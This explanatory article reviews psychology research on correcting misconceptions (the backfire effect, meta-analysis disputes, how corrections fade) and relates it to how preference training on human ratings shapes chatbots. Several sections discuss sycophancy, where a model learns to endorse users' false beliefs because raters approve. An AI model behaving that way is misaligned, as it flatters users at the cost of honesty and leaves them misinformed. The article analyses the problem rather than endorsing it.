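# When debunking explanations change people's minds, and what models trained on human ratings learn from it

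## What does correcting a false belief have to do with training a language model?

Debunking means telling people that something they believe is false, usually with the reason. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by showing people a correction and then measuring what they believe. Debunking became relevant to artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, because companies that build chatbots train the underlying language models, programs that generate text, partly on human judgements of their answers, and some of those answers concern false beliefs. When someone compares an answer that repeats a popular error with one that corrects it, their judgement helps determine how the chatbot will treat such errors in future.

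The central question is whether training on human ratings rewards a model for making an unwelcome truth convincing, for avoiding it, or for agreeing with the false belief.

### One misconception and four ways to respond to it

A misconception is a false belief that many people hold. A harmless example is the belief that an earthworm cut in half becomes two earthworms. A writer for Earthworm Watch, a project of Earthwatch and the Natural History Museum in London, hears about it more than anything else at public events. The belief is false for common earthworms, whose major organs lie between the head and the saddle, a swollen band closer to the head than the tail. A worm that loses only its tail can survive and regrow the missing segments, but a cut through the front part generally kills it. According to Live Science's *Will two worms grow from a worm cut in half?*, the severed tail cannot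 grow a new head, and it dies.

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization of Perionyx excavatus Development and Its Head Regeneration*, report that more than 90% of worms of one tropical species survive losing their heads and regenerate. A careful correction is therefore limited to common earthworms and doesn't rule out exceptions in other species.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they believe in the two worms. The chatbot can agree, correct the user without giving a reason, correct the user and explain why, or avoid the subject.

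| Kind of response | What it might look like |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement | Yes, each half grows back what it has lost, so you end up with two worms. |
| Bare denial | I don't think that's right. |
| Explained correction | Common earthworms can't do that. The vital organs are all near the head, so the front may live and regrow a tail, but the back half dies. |
| Avoidance | Earthworms are remarkable animals, and gardeners value what they do for the soil. |

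A correction is any message saying that a claim is false. A retraction is a correction that withdraws something the audience heard earlier, as when a newspaper takes back its report of what caused a fire. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by 22 researchers (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020), advises against relying on corrections that only say a claim is false. It recommends a detailed refutation, which explains why the claim is false and what is true instead.

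The second half of that advice often calls for an alternative explanation of the same facts. Anyone who has cut a worm with a spade has seen both pieces wriggle, and "no, it dies" doesn't explain the wriggling. Earthworm Watch explains that some earthworms shed the tail when a predator grabs them, and the moving tail distracts the attacker while the rest of the worm escapes. The planarian, a flatworm only distantly related to earthworms, does something like what the story describes and can rebuild its whole body from a sliver. A believer who learns both facts can still accept everything they saw, and perhaps most of what they heard as a child, while giving up the belief that an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms.

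The earthworm correction is not very hard to accept. Counterintuitive truths, which most people find wrong at first sight, are harder. For example, there are as many even numbers as natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), but it seems obvious that there are fewer, since the even numbers leave out every other natural number. A correction that only denies this looks like a mistake, and a reader has little reason to believe it without an explanation. The explanation pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without end. Every number in each collection gets exactly one partner, which is what mathematicians mean by "the same size" for infinite collections.

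Both claims are among the 266 misconceptions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues compiled at the language model developer Anthropic in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They define sycophancy as a model's pursuit of human approval in unwanted ways. With misconceptions, this means endorsing a user's false belief. For their experiment, they prepared denials without explanations, corrections with explanations, and persuasive paragraphs supporting the misconception. They did not include evasive responses, so the experiment cannot show how people would have judged them.

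An evasive answer is easy to overlook because it contains no error. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. One asks what happens to an earthworm cut in half. A copy of the question set on the data-hosting site Hugging Face, *truthful qa*, lists "the front half may survive" among the true answers and "you get two earthworms" among the false ones. The test counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so truthfulness scores alone cannot distinguish a model that explains from one that changes the subject. As Lin and colleagues point out, a model that responded "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful, so they separately score whether an answer is informative.

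Lewandowsky and colleagues advise against publicly debunking a myth that hardly anyone has heard, such as the idea that earwax dissolves concrete, because the correction would only introduce people to it. This advice suits a newspaper or health agency deciding what to publish, but it applies much less to a chatbot whose user has just stated the belief, since the only person reading the correction already knows the myth.

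### How ratings become habits

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. At that stage it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it, so developers then train it on examples of questions with good answers. Preference training follows. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four parts.

The developer shows a person, called a rater, a prompt and two or more responses, and the rater says which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The team used a screening test to hire 40 contractors and had them rank responses to prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters were mostly judging answers to other people's questions.

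**A preference model learns to predict the choices.** People cannot read every response that training produces, so the developer trains a second model, the preference model (or reward model), to stand in for them. It gives any response a score. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the raters' choices with a simple formula. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

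probability that a rater chooses A = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the preference model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The model can then score responses that no rater has seen.

**The language model is trained to get high scores.** It generates responses to a set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A simpler method, best-of-N, samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model.

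**Whatever raters tend to reward becomes more common.** Even a slight tendency can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose agreement with the earthworm story over an explained correction in 60 comparisons out of 100, and that the model starts out doing each half the time. The formula above puts agreement about 0.41 points ahead. In the standard set-up, full optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58, and the model ends up agreeing 98% of the time. Real training seldom reaches the exact optimum, and a real preference model captures raters' choices only roughly, but the model still shifts toward the answer raters favour. If raters instead favoured explaining by 60 to 40, the same arithmetic would produce a model that nearly always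 explains.

The formula has no separate term for whether a response is correct, so accuracy affects this process only through the raters. A developer can tell them to value accuracy, and they can reward it where they recognise it. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review.

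Training methods have changed since 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process. Some developers now train directly on the comparisons without a separate preference model, and some have another AI system do part of the judging. Large models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks results such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Such a program could perhaps check whether a model's answer about the earthworm is correct, but it could less easily check whether the answer would convince someone who believes that a cut earthworm becomes two worms. Developers still rely on somebody's judgement for qualities like that, and Lambert calls the resulting score "at best a proxy objective".

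### A changed mind and an approving rating

Psychologists who study correction test the people who might hold the false belief. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), a review of the field, sorts the usual measures into three groups. Researchers ask people how much they agree with the claim, often on a scale of 5, 7 or 11 points, ask what they intend to do, or ask questions that mention the claim only indirectly and count how often people rely on it. In the earthworm example, a researcher might ask how to get more worms into a compost heap. A participant who suggests cutting up the worms already there is still using the false belief, regardless of how they rated the claim.

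Each measure needs a comparison. Some researchers question the same people before and after the correction, others compare people who saw the correction with people who didn't, and some test again days or weeks later. With these comparisons, researchers can detect a backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people more convinced of the false claim than they were before, or than people who didn't see it. They use the indirect questions to detect the continued-influence effect, in which people keep using a claim in their reasoning although they remember the correction.

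Preference training includes none of this. It records once, usually right after reading, which response a rater liked better. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowd-workers read a prompt in which a user stated a misconception, then chose the better of two responses. Their instructions were minimal, but asked them not to check facts in outside sources. The paper states that the person judging "is not the user who believes the misconception". That suited the experiment's purpose, which was to find out whether independent people can tell a convincing case for the truth from a convincing case for an error. It did not test whether either response would have changed the user's mind.

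How well a rater's choice reflects a correction's effect on believers depends on what the rater already believes. A rater who knows that the tail of a worm cut in two dies can choose the correction without being persuaded by it, so her choice is weak evidence of its effect on a believer. A rater who has never thought about worms has to judge by how the paragraphs read, and a confident false paragraph may read as well as a true one. A rater who believes that both halves survive is in the believer's position, but her rating may still not match the correction's effect on her. She may mark down a correction that annoys her and yet drop the belief within a week, or she may choose one because it is courteous and well organised and keep the belief.

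Avoiding the question has an advantage with some of these raters. A rater who mistakes a counterintuitive truth for an error will see an explained correction as an elaborate error, while a pleasant remark about soil is inoffensive and contains nothing false. But the same rater might equally find the remark useless and prefer a response that at least addresses the question. We can't tell from reasoning alone which reaction is more common.

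Sometimes the rater is also the person who asked the question. On Arena, a platform that Lambert describes, users compare anonymous responses from different models, and a user who holds a misconception may well vote on its correction. That brings the rating closer to what a psychologist would want to measure, but users vote immediately, and nobody checks later whether they still hold the misconception. What psychologists know about changing believers' minds therefore applies to trained models only if the qualities that change a believer's mind also win a rater's approval, which needs separate evidence.

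## Do corrections make false beliefs stronger?

If corrections usually strengthened false beliefs, a chatbot would help its users by changing the subject instead of correcting them. Researchers took this possibility seriously for years, and some advised educators and journalists not to repeat a myth even to deny it. Much of the worry comes from a 2010 paper whose best-known result is based on the answers of 33 students.

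### The experiment on Iraqi weapons

For *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock Associated Press report in autumn 2005. The report described a 2004 campaign speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students got a version with an extra paragraph reporting the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons at the time of the 2003 invasion and no programme to make them.

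All the students then rated a statement on a five-point scale. It said that Iraq had possessed large stockpiles and an active weapons programme, but that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before American forces arrived. Among students who weren't conservative, 22% of those who saw no correction agreed, compared with 13% of those who saw it. Among conservatives, the figures were 32% and 64%. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

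The difference between the ideological groups was statistically significant, but the study included only 33 conservatives. The rounded percentages are possible only if at most 14 of them read the correction, so the doubling reflects the answers of four or five people.

Nyhan and Reifler repeated the weapons experiment with 197 students in spring 2006, using a shorter statement that left out the claim about hiding or destroying the weapons. This time the correction moved conservatives toward the truth. They suggested that the war had come to matter less to conservatives, that the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its justification for the war, or that the simpler statement left less room for argument.

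Two other experiments in the same round gave mixed results. Conservatives who read that tax revenue had fallen after Bush's tax cuts were more likely to say that the cuts had raised revenue than conservatives who saw no correction (67% against 36%). Liberals who read that Bush had not banned stem cell research barely changed their answers, but the correction didn't strengthen the false belief. There was no detectable difference between stories labeled as from the New York Times and those labeled as from Fox News.

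### Two ways a correction might backfire

Nyhan and Reifler explain the effect as a response to a threatened worldview. A committed reader who meets an unwelcome fact looks for objections to it, and in the process recalls other reasons for her original view. She may end up with more reasons in mind than she had before reading the correction, so she gives a stronger answer when a researcher asks what she believes. Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust of the media alone couldn't account for their result, because a distrustful reader would ignore the correction and keep the same belief.

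The other proposed route is familiarity, which requires no commitment. Denying a claim usually means repeating it, and people are more inclined to believe a statement they have met before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The details of a correction also fade from memory faster than the sense of having heard the claim. After a week, a reader might find "earthworms cut in half become two worms" familiar, forget that it came from a correction, and take the familiarity as a sign that it is true. If this account is right, backfire should grow with time, and a bare denial should be especially risky because it gives the reader little else to remember.

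For years the main evidence for this familiarity backfire effect was an unpublished study of a flyer that listed "myths" about the flu vaccine beside "facts". According to Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who read the flyer misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts after 30 minutes. They also reportedly viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who hadn't seen the flyer.

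Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017) reported a similar result in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. They divided 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples among four conditions. One group read a booklet that paired ten vaccine myths with facts from the World Health Organization, a second saw risk charts, a third saw photographs of sick children, and a control group read unrelated healthcare advice. A week later, the booklet group agreed more strongly than the control group that some vaccines cause autism, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Their average agreement had risen by more than a point since the day they read the booklet. They were also less willing than the control group to vaccinate a future child.

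### What happened when others looked for it

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) set out to identify which issues would cause corrections to backfire among liberals and which among conservatives. They showed people misleading statements by Democratic and Republican politicians, with or without a correction from a neutral government source. Their five experiments included more than 10,100 people and covered 52 issues, many chosen because they were highly polarised. They found no correction that backfired.

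Party loyalty still made a difference. *The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) reports that corrections significantly improved the factual beliefs of liberals on 85% of the issues, of moderates on 96% and of conservatives on 83%. Wood told Poynter, a journalism institute, in 2016 that people were "extra happy to adopt a factual correction" that contradicted the other side. When a correction embarrassed their own side, they generally still moved toward the facts, but less far. Their policy preferences did not change, so a person could accept that a politician was wrong about crime and still want the same laws.

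The interview may also help explain the 2005 result. In an earlier version of their paper, from 2016, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, Wood and Porter found a backfire on Iraqi weapons when they used a convoluted survey question, but not when they used a simpler one. The 2005 statement was also convoluted, and its wording may have affected the result. A conservative who accepted that Iraq had no weapons at the time of the invasion could suppose that Saddam Hussein had just got rid of them, and so could agree more strongly with the statement, which said that he had.

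In a second well-known study, *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (2015), Nyhan and Reifler surveyed 1,000 American adults and told some of them that the flu vaccine cannot give you flu, in words taken almost directly from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The correction reduced belief in the myth. Among the quarter of respondents who worried most about vaccine side effects, 51% of those who received the correction believed the myth, compared with 70% of those who didn't. But in the same quarter, only 27% of those who received the correction said they were likely to get the vaccine, compared with 46% of those who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler inferred that worried people had protected their attitude by thinking of other objections.

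This result is often cited as a backfire effect, but the correction did reduce the false belief. It was people's intention to get vaccinated that weakened. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the experiment as part of a larger study of flu vaccines and did not reproduce the backfire.

The most thorough replication of a familiarity study is *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023). It used the materials from Pluviano and colleagues' study to test 380 people in the United Kingdom, about three times as many as in the original, and measured each outcome with seven questions instead of one. It also added a condition in which people read the ten myths, labelled as myths, without the facts. This condition was close to a set of bare denials, so it should have been the most likely to backfire through familiarity.

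No condition left people with stronger misconceptions than the control group, either immediately or a week later. Reading the myths paired with facts immediately reduced both the belief that vaccines cause autism and concern about side effects, but the advantage over the control group was smaller a week later. The myths alone had no clear effect. Ecker and colleagues also found no backfire when they looked separately at parents and at the third of participants who were most wary of vaccines, or when they reran the analysis with only the three original questions. The populations were not identical, since their participants came from the United Kingdom and the original ones from Scotland and Italy, and the sample was too small to rule out very slight effects. But the original effect was large, and 380 people should have been enough to show it again.

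### How an unreliable question can look like backfire

Several competent teams did see corrections backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues argue in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022) that much of this comes from unreliable measurement. People who are asked how strongly they believe a claim will often answer differently three weeks later, even if nothing has happened in between. A question has high test–retest reliability if most people give nearly the same answer, relative to everyone else, both times. When reliability is low, some people will appear to have changed their minds in whichever direction a researcher is looking for.

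In this invented example, nine people each rate their belief that an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms on a scale from 0 to 10. Each person's real belief is 5, and a correction lowers it to 4. But the question is vague, so each time people answer it, they are equally likely to give a number two points below their real belief, exactly at it, or two points above it. The nine people below cover every combination of answers before and after the correction once.

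| Answer before the correction | Answers of those three people afterwards | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2, 4 and 6 | up 1 |
| 5 | 2, 4 and 6 | down 1 |
| 7 | 2, 4 and 6 | down 3 |

One person's answer rose from 3 to 6. Swire-Thompson and colleagues count a rise of two points or more as backfire, so they would count hers, although the correction lowered her real belief as it did everyone else's. The top row is even more misleading, because a researcher who selected the people with the lowest first answers would find that their average rose after the correction. This is an example of regression to the mean. Their first answers were low partly by chance, which usually doesn't repeat, so their second answers tend to be closer to their real beliefs.

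Leaving some people uncorrected would show that the correction didn't cause the rise. Without the correction, the second answers would be 3, 5 and 7 in every row, and three people out of nine would raise their answers by two points or more, compared with one in nine with the correction. A question that people answered more consistently would also help. If answers strayed by only one point in either direction, nobody who read the correction would raise their answer by two points.

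Real answers show much the same pattern. Swire-Thompson and colleagues had 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another rate 21 false claims, ranging from claims about the causes of the gender pay gap to the claim that Marmite, a yeast spread, is made mainly of meat. Some participants then read short corrections with explanations, while others read none, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief in a given claim rose by at least two points for an average of 13% of corrected people and 24% of uncorrected people. Such rises were also more common without correction in the second experiment. No single claim in either experiment showed significantly more of these rises among corrected people than among uncorrected people.

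The backfire rate varied greatly between claims, though. In the first experiment, belief in one claim rose in about 5% of corrected people, and belief in another rose in 32%. Corrections seemed to backfire more often on claims whose ratings were less reliable in the uncorrected group, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. The worldview account predicts more backfire on claims that people find important or believe strongly. But importance made no detectable difference, and in the second experiment belief rose most often for the claims that people believed least, as expected from regression to the mean.

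In Ecker and colleagues' vaccine data, people's answers changed even without a correction. Right after reading general advice on safer healthcare, 20% of the control group gave answers that were more hostile to vaccines than their earlier ones, compared with 5% of people who had read the myths with facts.

Regression to the mean cannot fully explain the 2005 weapons result, because Nyhan and Reifler questioned each student only once and compared randomly assigned groups. On average, noise does not favour one such group over another. But when a small group answers a single question, noise can easily produce a large difference, and journals are more likely to publish a striking result than an unremarkable one. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they reviewed 31 earlier studies. About half of the 72 measures were single questions, but these accounted for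 81% of the reported backfire effects.

The argument rests on only 21 claims. Low reliability is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a question is bad or that people have no settled opinion for it to measure. Unfamiliar claims had the least reliable ratings, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of novelty from that of noise.

### Where backfire might still occur

Defenders of the familiarity account now emphasise claims that are new to the reader, because a correction adds the most familiarity when someone has never heard the claim before. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this and found a small backfire effect in their first experiment. Across the study, however, people who read corrections of new claims generally believed those claims no more than people who had never encountered them.

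Autry and Duarte reported in 2021 that denials of unknown claims could increase belief in them. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) suggests that results may have differed between studies because some corrections were odd things to say. If a school writes to parents out of the blue to say that the new headteacher is not under arrest, they will reasonably wonder what prompted the letter. That inference about the speaker's reasons needn't involve familiarity with the claim. The 2023 study did not vary the oddness directly, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

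The evidence for worldview backfire comes from particular groups of people. Examples in *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* include Republicans who became less supportive of climate policy after reading about the health effects of climate change, and strong supporters of free markets who reacted against information about the scientific consensus. As with the flu vaccine, the Republican example concerns what people wanted done, not whether they believed a fact. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that, as far as they know, researchers have found worldview backfire only in subgroups of their samples, and that the subgroups have differed from study to study. A researcher who examines enough subgroups will eventually find one that moved the wrong way by chance. The team also lists eight papers in which researchers looked for the effect and did not find it. In one of them, *Processing political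 misinformation* (2017), correcting claims by Donald Trump left belief in them below its starting level in both experiments.

The backfire effect remains untested in some groups and situations. Most of these studies recruited students or online volunteers, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists. They suggest that future studies test corrections that people find acutely threatening or that concern a belief central to their identity. Ecker and colleagues partly did this by accounting for how central people's views on vaccines were to their identity. Even the most extreme tenth of their sample showed no backfire, but that was only about 38 people.

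Nyhan himself no longer thinks backfire explains much. He and Reifler later ran a study with Wood and Porter in which correcting a claim by Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan calls the effect "extremely rare in practice". He also objects to news reports that turned the original paper's claim, that corrections can "sometimes" increase misperceptions, into a general law that people ignore or twist any fact they dislike.

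Nyhan argues that false beliefs last because corrections help for a while and then fade, while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claim. Many corrections also never reach the people who need them. Of the Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website in the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check.

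## How much do corrections help, and for how long?

In his account of why false beliefs last, Nyhan assumes that corrections help somewhat before their effects fade. Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), pooled results from earlier studies, covering 65 attempts to correct misinformation. The average correlation between receiving a correction and holding more accurate beliefs was 0.35.

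Psychologists often express such results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. For groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.75. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, about 77% of corrected people believe the claim less than the average uncorrected person does. If the correction had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The table shows the same conversions for Walter and Murphy's other averages.

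| What the correction addressed | Correlation | Approximate *d* | Corrected people who believe less than the average uncorrected person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 0.27 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Marketing | 0.18 | 0.37 | 64% |
| Politics | 0.15 | 0.30 | 62% |
| Misinformation invented for the experiment | 0.48 | 1.09 | 86% |
| Real-world misinformation | 0.14 | 0.28 | 61% |

The overall average is higher than the figure for any of the three subjects, probably because many experiments correct invented events, such as a warehouse fire in a fictional news report. A reader who learned of the fire ten minutes ago has no stake in what caused it. Real misinformation is harder to correct because people may have heard it many times and built other beliefs on it. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how well a chatbot can correct something its user has believed since childhood.

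Single experiments sometimes report much larger effects. *Would I lie to you?*, a study of fact-checks of British politicians, found that belief in the politicians' false claims fell by a *d* of 1.25 in one group and 1.63 in another. In the first of its two experiments, it made no difference whether the politician belonged to the participant's own party. These effects are larger than the 0.30 for politics partly because of how they were calculated. The researchers compared the same people before and after the fact-checks, and divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, not of the beliefs. If nearly everyone's belief changes by a similar amount, that standard deviation is small, so even a modest average change produces a large *d*.

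### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023 Chan and Albarracín published *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, which concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were, on average, not successful. They later fixed some coding errors, which lowered the average effect from 0.19 to 0.11. The revised figure comes from 75 reports and 245 effect sizes, and its 95% interval, from −0.04 to 0.26, includes zero.

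*Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) attributes Chan and Albarracín's null result to "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types". One type is the false belief that a correction removes, and the other is the false belief that remains. Chan and Albarracín counted the first as positive and the second as negative, then combined them. Simmons had made the same objection a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), on the research methods blog Data Colada.

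An invented example shows what this does. Suppose people who have read nothing on the subject rate the claim that earthworms sleep through a full moon at 20 out of 100. People who read a false article about it rate the claim at 60, and people who read the article and then a correction rate it at 40. Two teams study this correction:

- Team A compares people who read only the article with people who also read the correction. Belief is 20 points lower in the corrected group, so the team's result enters the meta-analysis as +20.
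- Team B compares the corrected group with people who read neither text. Belief is still 20 points higher in the corrected group, so this result enters as −20.

The average is zero, even though both teams studied a correction that removed half of the false belief the article had created. Simmons compares this to a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

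Changing how well the correction works shows what other values of the average would mean.

| Belief after the correction | Team A's result | Team B's result | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (all the added belief is gone) | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| 30 | +30 | −10 | +10 |
| 40 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 50 | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| 60 (nothing has changed) | 0 | −40 | −20 |

An average of zero therefore means that the correction undid half of the misinformation's effect. The average also depends on how many teams choose each design. If three teams used Team A's design for every one that used Team B's, the correction that leaves belief at 40 would score +10 instead of zero. Simmons notes that the published 0.11 is positive largely because the dataset contains more results from designs like Team A's.

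Chan and Albarracín defend their method in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). By "debunking" they mean eliminating a misconception, not just weakening it, and they say their preregistered aim was to find out what makes corrections work better or worse, not to estimate an average. Only 28% of the experiments measured both how much belief the correction removed and how much remained, while 45% measured only the first and 27% only the second, so combining the two kinds of effect let the researchers use more of the data. They accept that a combined effect of zero means as much correction as persistence. They also write that a negative effect would indicate backfire, but this doesn't follow, because the average in the fourth row of the table is negative even though the correction lowered belief by ten points.

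Chan and Albarracín's other argument concerns publication bias. Studies of how much belief a correction removes seem to be missing weak results, as if researchers had left failed corrections unpublished. Studies of how much belief remains seem to be missing results in which little remained. When Chan and Albarracín pooled the two kinds of study, the results looked more symmetrical, and they took this as a sign that the combined estimate was more valid. The two biases may partly cancel out, but even an unbiased combined estimate would not measure whether corrections reduce belief.

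In a separate response to Simmons, Chan and Albarracín object that they integrated the effects with established multivariate methods rather than "averaging" them. The result is almost the same either way, since Simmons calculates a simple average of 0.1138 and the multivariate method gives 0.1099. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) re-ran the original data and code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and confirmed the main results, which supports the calculation but not the decision to pool the effects.

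Two findings still hold with the corrected data. The effect on belief is 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50) when Chan and Albarracín analyse it separately, and the belief that remains after correction is 0.34 (0.12 to 0.55), both clearly different from zero. Corrections of science misinformation therefore reduce belief, but corrected people still believe the claim more than people who never saw it, as Walter and Tukachinsky also found in their 2020 meta-analysis of the continued-influence effect. *Debunking* (2017), an earlier meta-analysis by a team overlapping with Chan and Albarracín's, had reported the two effects separately and found both to be large.

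The exact effect sizes are less certain. If failed corrections are missing from the literature, 0.39 is too high, and Simmons advises against citing even the separate averages because the underlying studies are so different. The pooled measure is more useful for the comparisons Chan and Albarracín originally intended, because a better correction raises both teams' results, bringing Team B's closer to zero. Chan and Albarracín's finding that corrections do worse on politically polarised subjects doesn't depend on whether the overall average differs from zero.

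Both sides also checked how other researchers had cited the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues estimated that 35% of the 52 papers they checked cited it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín re-examined the same papers and agreed that only six, or about 12%, did so. They rejected several others for referring to the debunking effect, not the correction effect. One rejected paper, by Vendeville, described debunking as "rarely effective at best", but few readers would understand "debunking" there to mean a combined index.

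An experiment can avoid this problem by including three groups: people who see nothing, people who see the misinformation, and people who see both the misinformation and a correction. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* used this design in the summer of 2021. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The misinformation raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while the fact-checks lowered them by at least 0.59. The fact-checks must therefore have reduced false beliefs that people already held. That is closer to a chatbot's situation than an experiment that creates a false belief and then corrects it.

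### How quickly the effect fades

Most of the effects in the four countries were still detectable more than two weeks later, but they could have been much smaller by then than at first. American studies have found that such effects fade quickly.

The largest of these is *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2023), by Coppock, Gross and colleagues, who ran eight experiments with 17,629 people in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. The article reported that 66% of the effect of fact-checks on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks, but both numbers were left over from an earlier version of the analysis. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, a list of eighteen corrections on Coppock's website, gives 48.9% after one week and 34.3% after more than two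 weeks, with an interval from −7% to 76% for the later figure. It also withdraws the claim that the effect was still detectable after more than two weeks.

Only six issues had a third round of questions, which partly explains the wide interval. Five of them showed a clear effect at first, but only one still did by the third round. That correction concerned whether Donald Trump had said "Good" in response to the separation of children from their parents, and its effect had barely faded.

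*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely disappeared within two weeks. Reminders of the correction made the effects last significantly longer. By contrast, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found no such fading in the two months after people discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model.

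How fast a correction seems to fade depends on the comparison. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people tested immediately after seeing a false claim gave it an average belief rating of 1.92 if it came with a fact-check and 3.88 if it didn't. Among others tested later, the averages were 3.82 and 5.06. The advantage of the fact-checked group fell from 1.96 points to 1.24, so about 63% of it remained. Most of the benefit seems to have gone if we look only at the rise from 1.92 to 3.82, but that comparison leaves out the rise in belief among people who saw no fact-check.

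Fact-checks had a less lasting effect on people who had not seen the claim beforehand. Their average rating was 2.37 at the immediate test and 3.99 at the later one. The later rating was no longer reliably below the 4.29 average among people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* also found that such corrections no longer reduced people's reliance on the misinformation after a week.

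Forgetting probably accounts for part of the decline. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate the accuracy of news headlines on a scale of 1 to 4. The researchers then corrected some of the false headlines by showing the false detail, the true detail, or both in turn, each with a label. Participants rated the headlines again straight away, and once more after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people). Belief in the corrected headlines fell and then rose, but even after a month it was lower than belief in uncorrected ones. Showing both details worked best at both delays, although those corrections were also on screen twice as long.

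When people still confidently recognised that a headline had been false, they continued to doubt it. When they recognised the correction on the first day but not a month later, their belief returned to about where it had started. In some cases, people who never recognised the correction rated the headline as more accurate than they had at first. These results fit Wahlheim and colleagues' suggestion that remembering the correction keeps belief down. But they couldn't randomly assign people to forget, and coming to believe a headline may itself lead someone to conclude that nobody corrected it.

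The order of the material in a correction seems to matter less than whether people remember the correction. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared two ways of correcting false claims about cancer, one of which placed the false claim between true statements. Both reduced belief in the false claims, and neither worked better than the other immediately or two weeks later.

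If raters judge two explanations equally good at first reading, preference training does not train a model to favour the one that people will still remember a month later.

### Accepting the fact and keeping the preference

*Processing political misinformation* (2017), the study of Trump's claims described in the previous section, also asked people how they planned to vote. The corrections weakened his supporters' belief in his false claims but did not change their voting preferences. In Nyhan and Reifler's study with Wood and Porter, correcting Trump likewise had no measurable effect on what his supporters thought of him.

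The 2020 election experiments were large enough to detect a small effect. Coppock and colleagues asked people to rate the politicians and institutions involved in each claim on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that runs from cold to warm, and called the effects on attitudes "minuscule". They had underestimated these effects because a line of code selected everyone instead of only the people in the relevant experiment, so people who had never seen a claim diluted its apparent effect. The errata raise the average effect of a correction on attitudes from about 0.2 points to 0.80, which is statistically significant. Corrections still changed beliefs about thirteen times as much as attitudes.

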